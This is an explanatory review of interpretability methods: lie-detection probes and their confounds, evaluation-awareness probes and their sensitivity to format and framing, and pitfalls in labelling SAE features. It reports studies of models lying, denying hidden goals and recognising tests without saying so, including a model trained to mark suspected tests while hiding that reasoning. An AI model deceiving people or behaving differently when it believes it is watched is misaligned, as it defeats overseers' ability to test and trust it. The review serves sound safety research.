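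On the compliance set, the probe with the lowest AUROC, 0.032, ranks the wrong number in the right brackets above the right number in the wrong brackets about 97% of the time. Its scores are therefore strongly related to compliance, or to something that accompanies it. Eight of the nine earlier probes have AUROCs below 0.4 on this set.

The "Are you being deceptive?" probe is the exception, scoring 0.956 on compliance, but its sign is probably wrong, because it scores 0.196 with separate prompts and 0.000 on persona belief. Reversing the sign raises those two scores to 0.804 and 1.000 but lowers the compliance score to 0.044, which is low like the other probes' scores.

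However, the three sets don't fully explain the persona results. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt has the lowest compliance score, yet it is the best of the earlier probes when both answers share the persona prompt. The chat-reply probe and the "Did you lie?" probe score fairly similarly on the three sets but score 0.885 and 0.328 on the persona test. Putting a number in square brackets and staying in character are both forms of compliance, but a probe can evidently respond to one without responding much to the other.

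### How a truth probe ends up inverted

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reproduced the inversion in a simple game. A model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell it to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. In conversations with the ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on these conversations is therefore identical whether its labels are the true bit or the prescribed answer.

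In conversations with the rival, the two labels are opposites. Every pair that the probe ranks correctly for one label is wrong for the other, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}}=1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

For a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive the rival every time, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 as a truth detector, and therefore 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the 0.006 alone is not enough to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may simply detect a stored copy of the prompt, which states the secret bit.

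A probe doesn't always invert when two labels coincide in its training data. In two models that gave the rival the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 as truth detectors. Finding out which label a probe will follow outside its training data requires data in which the labels differ.

### Training data in which the instructed answer is false

Von Klinski and colleagues applied this remedy to lie detection. The chat-reply probe's training data consist of statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and their negations. They added questions to this data, along with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled as true and "No" as false.

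The models gave the obedient, false reply more than 99% of the probability split between the two replies. The true reply in these examples is therefore both disobedient and less likely, which is not the case for the true plain statements. A probe that relied on either compliance or likelihood would get one part of the training data wrong.

The repaired probe scores 1.000 on all three sets for Llama. When both answers are given under the persona prompt, it scores 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. Of the earlier probes, only the one trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt does comparably well, scoring 0.901, 0.934 and 0.955 respectively.

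The new examples clearly account for the change in compliance. Adding them without any new subject matter raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000, but raised the persona score only from 0.885 to 0.975. Most of the improvement on Llama's persona test had come earlier, when moving the probe from the last word of the statement to the marker that ends the reply raised the score from 0.607 to 0.898. The new data probably matter more on Gemma 4, where the chat-reply probe scored only 0.215.

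Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are weak evidence that the repaired probe detects truth, since its training data were designed to make those two cues unreliable. The persona test is stronger evidence because it involves new topics and no explicit order to answer falsely. But truth also conflicts with likelihood and compliance in the persona test, so the test still favours a probe trained to ignore them.

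On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, which would normally count as passing. It also scores 1.000 on the original persona responses, but only 0.171 when both answers are under the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that unidentified confounds remain, and the repaired probe may depend on one too. Its weakest result is 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3. They suggest that models are trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds are entangled with real ones.

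Other researchers now build this separation into their data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its four classes of examples so that the answer alone doesn't predict the label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) balanced 163,016 transcripts by label and controlled for length and number of messages. Their probe separated denials by a model that had a hidden goal from identical denials by a model that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.995.

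### Whose belief makes a statement a lie?

All these scores depend on judging lies by the default assistant's beliefs. If we judge by the persona's beliefs instead, a flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is sincere, and the inserted sentence about a round Earth is the lie. This swaps the labels in the shared-prompt test and changes the "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC on Gemma 4 from 0.171 to 0.829. A model that stays in character might well treat the round-Earth sentence as a lie when asked about it.

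In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give good reasons to take this view seriously. They compare role-play to acting, in which people say false things without trying to deceive, and note that one could deny that fiction is false at all. They also argue that a prompt can change what a model believes. When a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, Gemini usually kept to that identity under questioning. When the role was less plausible, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. Cooney and colleagues themselves warn that some role-play prompts may produce sincere belief.

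Measurements of whether role-play changes a model's beliefs give mixed results. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to compare falsehoods that historical figures would have accepted with falsehoods on similar topics that they would have rejected. With a persona prompt, Llama's scores were higher for the accepted falsehoods for all 15 personas. Yet even after training on in-character answers, the scores for those falsehoods rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play mostly changes what models say. However, they used probes trained on plain true and false statements, and a similar probe scored only 0.607 in the shared-prompt test.

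The results don't fully support the "Did you lie?" probe even if lies are defined by the persona's belief. Under that definition, the original responses contain no lies, because the assistant and the persona both say what they believe, yet the probe separates their responses perfectly on Gemma 4. A small but consistent difference between two sincere answers could produce this result, because AUROC measures only order. The results on the Nora questions are harder to explain, because the probe ranks 42 above 13, the answer Nora believes. The probe may be responding to a mixture of truth, suspicious prompts and out-of-character answers.

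The probe also performs poorly where the definition matters less. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a hidden belief, for example that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. They kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.65, where chance is 0.5. It was 0.81 on the same base models when they were prompted to lie.

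The default assistant's belief is a sensible standard for a company that wants to stop false claims from reaching users, because a claim is equally wrong whether or not the persona is sincere. The persona test is less relevant for detecting an intention to deceive. The repaired probe's success shows that information about the truth is still available while the model denies it. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieves its own answer, because a model playing a flat-earther needs some of that information to produce the right denials.

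### Unfamiliar text

A lie detector can also fail because the activations themselves no longer separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models by altering statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the words into Yoda's speech style, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and swapped their true/false labels to match.

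They measured how unfamiliar each text was by its perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. For OLMo, whose training data are public, texts with lower perplexity tended to contain phrases more common in those data (correlation −0.69).

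Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the data, so a drop in the score can't come from a mismatch between training and test text. Most studies don't rule out this explanation. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), for instance, reports that the AUROC of an honesty direction fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions, but that direction was found using the original wording.

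Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. The scores fell as perplexity rose, and Haller and colleagues summarised the decline by the slope of a straight line. On these statements, the slope for probes with hidden layers was −0.43 for the 8B model, −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. On exam questions, the 8B model's slope was −1.76. These slopes are hard to compare between models because the same text has a different perplexity for each model. If perplexity rises a lot, even a large fall in AUROC produces a gentle slope.

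Familiarity doesn't fully explain these results. Translation lowered the scores without measurably raising perplexity, and negation had no effect on the newly trained probes. Some alterations may also destroy information, since a few typos in a short sentence can make a city's name unrecognisable. Haller and colleagues found an equally steep decline on questions the model answers correctly, but they selected those questions by its answers to the original wording, and the model may not answer them correctly once the text is garbled.

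A probe's AUROC moves towards 0.5 when the distinction between true and false is lost, and can fall far below 0.5 when a cue the probe relies on is reversed. A lie detector that scores 0.5 on badly typed messages may therefore need a model that understands them better, while one that scores 0.1 needs different training data.

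## What do evaluation-awareness probes track?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Safety tests are misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises them. Researchers want to detect this awareness from the model's activations because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 did (45.5% against 12.5%), but it brought up the possibility of a test unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

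As with lie detection, evaluation awareness is confounded with other features of the data. Test prompts usually look like benchmark questions, and probes respond strongly to that format. Probe scores also depend heavily on the wording researchers choose when building the probe.

### The difference-of-means direction

Most of these studies don't train a classifier. They build a direction from two averages:

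1. Write pairs of prompts that contrast a test with ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use 16 pairs from an earlier study. One version tells the model that it is talking to an AI evaluator, and the other that it is talking to a real user.
2. Run both versions through the model and record one activation for each at a given layer, for example at the last token.
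3. Average the activations for the evaluation prompts, do the same for the deployment prompts, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Divide the result by its length, which leaves a direction of length 1.
5. Score a new text by how far its activation extends along this direction.

If $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ are the activations for the evaluation and deployment versions of pair $i$, the direction $\mathbf{v}$ and the score of a new activation $\mathbf{x}$ are

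$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{a}_i-\mathbf{b}_i),\qquad s=\mathbf{x}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on evaluation prompts and (2, −2) on deployment prompts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new activation of (1, 2) scores 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. The direction includes anything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, whether it is the idea of a test or just the words that express it.

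Researchers train a probe at every layer, compute its AUROC on held-out prompts and report the best layer. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B can distinguish real test prompts from real deployment prompts. Later studies compared models of different sizes, and their results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that scores rise with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no steady trend in six Qwen 2.5 models and a decline in Gemma 2, from 0.756 for the 2B model to 0.586 for the 27B model.

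### Benchmark format and evaluation context

In ordinary data, evaluation prompts come from benchmarks with fixed layouts, and deployment prompts come from chats. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from context by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. Devbunova instructed it to preserve the intent of each request and not to mention a test.

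The median benchmark question was also longer than the median chat request, at 248 characters against 113. To control for length, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and matched the questions in each band with the same number of chat requests from that band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.

The standard probe in the table below was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. Both are linear classifiers on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

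| Prompts | Intended context | Format | Standard probe: classified as evaluation (%) | Paired probe: classified as evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Chat requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten chat requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

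The standard probe classified almost every chat request rewritten in a benchmark layout as evaluation. It flagged almost none of the requests that DeepSeek rewrote in an academic tone without that layout, so formality doesn't explain the result. Some rewrites accidentally included an answer, but removing those answers raised the false-alarm rate from 55–70% to 94–95%.

So the probe tracks format. The model may still recognise tests, because format is good evidence of a test. Someone who received a bare question with four answer options would probably take it for an exam question, and a model could reasonably do the same. The label "deployment" describes where the request came from, which isn't in the model's input.

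The paired probe makes far fewer of these mistakes, and Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the training and test prompts came from the same sources and a probe could learn to recognise those sources. Each casual evaluation prompt is the opening line of a dialogue, without the question that followed it in the benchmark. It contains little to indicate a test, so the 100% score more likely reflects the style of the dialogues, which are also shorter than the other prompts. The probe could also recognise the rewritten requests by DeepSeek's style. A better test would use evaluation and deployment prompts from sources not used in training. The study covered only linear probes on one model.

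*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the paired probe as recovering a genuine context signal, but it uses Devbunova's prompts for other tests and doesn't repeat the paired training. When asked to judge the context, models reached an AUROC of at most 0.622 in 32 runs, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491. Difference-of-means probes on ten Gemma models scored 0.631 to 0.752 at their best layers, but 0.459 to 0.601 on average over all layers. Picking the best of several dozen layers on the test data inflates the score, so the probe results are weak support for a context signal.

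### Changing only the framing

Even when format and task are the same, researchers have to choose how to tell the model that it is being tested. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much this choice matters. Noël wrote six short passages that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. Every pair framed the same task texts, so differences between the 36 resulting probe directions can come only from the framings.

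Noël tested the directions on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Manek and Chaudhary et al. had also used. The score is the distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at the best layer, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7. The table gives scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Every row uses the same evaluation framing, which describes an oversight team watching the session.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
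|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| An application sending routine requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size if they chose the agent framing, but that it shrinks if they chose the private chat. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

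The directions also differ between pairs of framings. Noël measured their similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of framings, built on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The value of 0.9995 is so high largely because both framings surround the same task, which cancels out most of the task's effect. Even a single task gives nearly the same direction as the full set (0.9925). In Manek's prompts, which vary more, directions from separate halves had a cosine of 0.931, still far above 0.37. But unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions usually have a cosine near 0, so the 36 directions do have something in common, which may include the idea of a test.

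### Variance components

A variance component is the part of the spread in a set of scores that comes from one source, such as the model or the framing. Suppose model A scores 0.20 with one framing and 0.30 with another, while model B scores 0.30 and 0.20. Both models average 0.25, and so do both framings. All of the spread comes from the interaction between model and framing, because each model scores higher with a different framing.

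Adding test prompts would only make these four scores more precise. Someone who used just the first framing would become more certain that B is ahead, even though the models are level on average across both framings.

In the four Qwen2.5 models, the model itself accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test prompts. Noël uses these components to estimate how reliably a study can rank models:

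$$R=\frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m}+\sigma^2_{mf}/k+\sigma^2_{mi}/n+\sigma^2_{r}/(kn)}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{mf}$ is the variance due to the interaction between model and framing, $\sigma^2_{mi}$ is the variance due to the interaction between model and test prompts, and $\sigma^2_r$ is the remaining variance. The study uses $k$ pairs of framings and $n$ groups of test prompts. An $R$ of 1 means the differences between average scores reflect only differences between models.

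With one pair of framings and one group of test prompts, $R$ is 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because the large term $\sigma^2_{mf}/k$ stays the same. Unlimited framings with the existing test prompts would raise it to 0.541. Raising it further would require more test prompts.

Noël estimates that about nine pairs of framings would reach the conventional standard of 0.80 if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest. The measured differences were smaller, so a low share for the model can mean that the four models are similar or that the probe is a poor instrument.

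### Small models, designed framings and four data points

A correlation across four models can easily be large by chance. Noël acknowledges that random slopes would produce both positive and negative correlations under all six evaluation framings 83% of the time, so the sign changes alone are weak evidence. To check whether the slopes were random, Noël split the test prompts into halves 20 times and calculated all 36 slopes on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of prompts. The slopes are therefore largely repeatable for these four models, but a fifth model might not fit them.

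The largest of the four has only 7 billion parameters. Noël later repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to almost +1 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to almost +1 in OLMo-2. The model accounted for a larger share of the variance, 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. In OLMo-2, 83% of the framings gave a positive correlation, so the trend is less arbitrary. All of these models are still much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

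Another objection is that Noël designed the framings, and a more varied set produces a larger framing effect. Noël accepts that the size of the effect depends on the set, but replies that the correlations from both published studies fall within the range of the 36 pairs. This reply is weak because the range runs from −0.99 to +0.94, so almost any correlation would fall within it.

The experiment also doesn't establish that framing caused the disagreement between the two studies. Both studies follow Nguyen and colleagues and describe a synthetic set of 203 contrasting prompts, apparently the same one. The studies' choice of models is a more likely cause. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis. In their appendix, Qwen scores don't rise with model size, which agrees with Manek.

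Noël did find other choices that published descriptions leave open, such as whether to include whitespace tokens in the average and which layers to consider. Across 12 versions of the procedure that fit the published description, these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

### Content-free directions

The 400 test prompts have the problem that Devbunova describes, because the evaluation prompts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are requests from real users. A text-only baseline that counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" for evaluation and "write" for deployment. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

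When two sets of prompts differ in so many ways, even an arbitrary direction separates them to some extent. Choosing the best of dozens of layers and ignoring the sign raises its score further. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore too low a bar, and Noël compared the published scores with those of content-free directions. Like control tasks, these keep the procedure and remove the meaning:

$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i(\mathbf{a}_i-\mathbf{b}_i),\qquad r_i=+1\text{ or }-1\text{ at random}$$

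Each difference $\mathbf{a}_i-\mathbf{b}_i$ points from deployment to evaluation. Reversing a random selection of them cancels whatever they have in common, including any representation of being tested. Noël drew 200 directions this way for each of four Qwen2.5 models that Manek had scored. Manek's code can format the prompts in two ways and doesn't record which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both.

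The content-free directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. No model beat its content-free directions by at least two standard deviations in both formats, though one did in the first and two others did in the second.

If a probe scores no better than a content-free direction, its score is no evidence that it detects evaluation. The probe's direction may still contain relevant information that these test prompts can't reveal. For the larger set of models that Chaudhary and colleagues studied, Noël could correct only for the advantage of choosing the best layer. This weaker check lowered the correlation with model size from 0.600 to 0.561, so the upward trend remained.

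The same test prompts undermine Nayan and colleagues' stronger claim that the internal signal doesn't depend on format. They trained a classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations for the original prompts, then tested it on held-out prompts with added text, such as a request to answer in a particular format. The model's own accuracy at recognising tests fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the classifier's AUROC stayed above 0.98. But they added the same text to evaluation and deployment prompts, so the original differences in format and vocabulary remained. A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance in the same test.

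### Matched pairs with unmatched test prompts

Heidari and colleagues argue that their direction is unlikely to reflect surface features because the two prompts in each of their 16 pairs have the same style and content, and differ only in the words that indicate a test or a real user. In all six models they tested, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction at the best layer distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real chat requests with an AUROC above 0.7.

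Matching the pairs keeps differences in topic and length from affecting the direction, but Noël's pairs were also matched, and the directions computed from them still varied with the framing. Heidari and colleagues used only one set of pairs, so they couldn't have detected this variation.

Their test prompts aren't matched. As they acknowledge, the honesty benchmark and the chats differ in topic, style and length, and a direction built from matched pairs can still respond to those differences. One result suggests that it does. When they averaged the scores over all tokens in Nemotron, the 49B model, the AUROC in the middle layers was about 0.3, and the threshold they had set using two other benchmarks classified prompts in the wrong direction. A detector of tests should put prompts from all three benchmarks on the same side of the threshold.

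They also tried random directions, which had an average AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer. That average is expected for any test data, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. A fairer comparison would take the best layer for each random direction, as Noël did for the content-free ones.

### A label for each prompt

All of these tests label a prompt by its source or framing, which doesn't show whether the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues created a more direct label by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training made the model keep the symbol but largely stop discussing tests in its written reasoning.

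The model's use of the symbol depends on more than format. The model added it to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but to only 0.1% when the system prompt said that this was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, an instruction telling the model that it was an evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. Without such instructions, the model relied mostly on whether the questions looked like exam questions. Format is part of how this model recognises a test, so removing every effect of format from a probe could also remove some of the awareness the probe is meant to detect.

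Donnelly and colleagues then used activations from before the answer to predict whether the symbol would appear. The direction from the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used had AUROCs of 0.477, 0.494 and 0.443 on three of four datasets. It reached 0.931 on the fourth, but the first word of the prompts in that dataset, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The best of ten probes, which used examples of the original model's reasoning about tests, had a median AUROC of 0.661.

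Yet adding the 16-pair direction to the model's activations raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. A direction can therefore influence whether a model treats a prompt as a test, even if it can't be used to tell whether the model already does so.

This is one specially trained model. The researchers built the probes on the original version, so the training may have changed the activations the probes read. But the model's use of the symbol is good evidence that it distinguishes tests from other requests. The near-chance scores are therefore evidence against this way of measuring evaluation awareness and give no reason to think models lack it.

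## Why can a feature's strongest examples suggest the wrong meaning?

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. These texts tend to have several properties in common, and the feature may respond to only one of them, so the label may name the wrong one. The usual check often misses this mistake because it compares those texts with random ones that lack all of the shared properties.

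*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, follows the typical procedure. A language model writes the label after reading the texts with the highest feature values and a sample that favours high values. A second model then reads the label and 14 test texts: two with the highest values, two from a sample that favours high values, and ten random ones. It predicts which texts make the feature fire, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Researchers call this kind of test "detection". If the feature does not fire on any of the ten random texts, always predicting that it won't fire scores 71%.

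### Neuron 221

Concern about strongest examples predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the final layer, one per neuron, and found the sentences with the highest value for a given neuron. Neuron 221's apparent meaning depended on which dataset the sentences came from.

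| Dataset | Sentences | What the strongest examples share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means. |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They report a historical event and begin with its date. |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket or briefcase. |

Someone with only the Quora data would label the neuron "questions about the meaning of songs", which correctly describes its strongest Quora examples but not the neuron itself.

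To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth dataset of random Wikipedia text and showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction in the space of activations, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were strongest examples or random.

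| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern (%) | They disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80 | 8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82 | 18 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 | 38 |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't just imagining the patterns they found. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern isn't evidence that a neuron has a special meaning. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, though this comes from a small sample, because the 25 sets are the total for all four datasets.

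Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. The four datasets occupy separate regions of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. Similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the ten strongest examples are often neighbours that share a topic, whatever the direction means. Unusual sentences also appear repeatedly, with the most distant 1% of Quora questions accounting for 48% of the top examples. Removing that 1%, or even the most distant 10%, didn't eliminate the illusion.

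They distinguish three ways in which a model may arrange a concept:

- A global concept becomes more common along one direction from any starting point.
- A dataset-level concept does so only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept forms a cluster but has no direction of its own.

The ten strongest examples can look equally coherent in all three cases. To tell global from dataset-level directions, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by a neuron's value and counted words in each band. Within a single dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band in 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so BERT does have some global directions.

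### Label scores on different corpora

Researchers designed SAEs to avoid the mixed meanings of neurons, but the labels of SAE features still depend on which texts the labelling model reads. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for SAE features of two models on four corpora: the Pile and C4 (both largely web text), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. They measured how consistent the scores were across corpora using the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature has the same score on all four corpora.

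The intraclass correlation of detection scores across corpora was 0.15 for the small model Pythia-160M and 0.41 for Apertus-8B. The average score didn't show this inconsistency. In Pythia, it stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 while individual features' scores rose and fell.

Some of this variation is legitimate, since Wikipedia may contain little text that activates a programming feature. But drawing new firing examples from the same corpus gave even less consistent scores in Apertus (0.07) and similarly inconsistent ones in Pythia (0.18), so much of the variation is sampling noise. Rewording the labels had little effect, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.82. A high score on one sample from one corpus is therefore weak evidence about any particular feature.

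### Strong and weak firing

Even within one corpus, the strongest examples may differ from the many texts on which a feature fires weakly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this without labels in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They divided each feature's firing examples into ten bands by strength. A judge saw four examples from one band and one text on which the feature did not fire, and had to pick out that text. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

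The two researchers judged 56 features and found the intruder in 65% of cases, or 78% for the strongest bands. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.84. Detection scores based on labels correlated with the human results at only 0.50, so an understandable feature can score low because its label is poor.

In a second version, all five texts made the feature fire, but the intruder came from a different band. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the intruder would be hard to spot. But when four texts came from the strongest band and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51% of the time. When four were weak and one was strong, accuracy fell to about 13%, perhaps because weak examples vary so much that a strong one doesn't stand out. A label that fits only the strongest examples can therefore be wrong about most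 of the texts that make the feature fire. However, the features came from a model with only 135 million parameters, and the most understandable ones stayed understandable even in their weakest bands.

### Easy negatives

Suppose a corpus of 10,000 texts contains 100 customer complaints. The word "refund" appears in 20 of these complaints and nowhere else. A feature fires only on "refund". All the texts it fires on are complaints, so a language model labels it "customer complaints".

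A detection test with ten firing texts and ten random silent ones will probably approve this label. Only 80 of the 9,980 silent texts are complaints, so the chance that a random ten include none is

$$\left(1-\frac{80}{9980}\right)^{10}\approx 0.92$$

In those 92% of tests, the label gets all 20 predictions right, although the feature fires on only 20 of the 100 complaints. If the ten texts on which the feature doesn't fire are instead complaints that don't mention a refund, the label wrongly predicts that it fires on all ten, and the label's score falls to 50%. The label "the word 'refund'" scores 100% on both tests.

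If every complaint in the corpus mentions a refund and no other text does, harder negatives from that corpus can't separate the labels "complaint" and "refund". Separating them requires new texts, such as a complaint about noise and a letter about a tax refund.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two feature labels that failed on new texts. One feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but it didn't fire on sentences written to fit that label. It fired instead on the word "Hates" in film titles. Another feature, labeled "web development instructions", also didn't fire on texts written to fit its label.

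Intruder detection has the same weakness. If a feature's four examples are complaints that mention refunds and the intruder is a recipe, the judge can pick out the recipe because it isn't a complaint or because it lacks the word "refund". The method uses no labels, so it avoids errors in their wording, but it doesn't show which shared property the feature responds to.

The way a test is built can also reveal the answers. In fuzzing, a variant of detection, some words in each text are marked and the judge decides whether they fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. Texts on which the feature did not fire had 3.6 marks on average, and texts on which it fired had 1.9. A rule that counted marks and ignored the label had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared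 with 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

Chen had to reconstruct the marks and gave the rule the number of marks used in texts where the feature was silent. A similar rule without that number still outscored the language models on 500 other GPT-2 features, 0.902 to 0.844. The language models didn't seem to use the count, so the published scores aren't necessarily inflated. But a score of 0.84 can't show that a label is good if a rule that ignores the label scores higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every label score, much as a text-only baseline is reported alongside a probe's score.

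### Does the feature fire on similar new texts?

A feature's firing examples don't reveal which similar texts it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this in three steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, ten of them the strongest and five from a sample that favours high values.
2. Have GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages that keep every trait the 15 have in common.
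3. Count the share of new passages on which the feature fires. This share is the feature's sensitivity.

The language model receives no label. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to trigger the feature, apparently because labels were often too general.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and could test 2,061 of them. Of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, most fired reliably, but 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether flaws in the new texts explained the failures, human annotators compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to trigger a feature as indistinguishable from its firing examples, compared with 83% of real firing examples.

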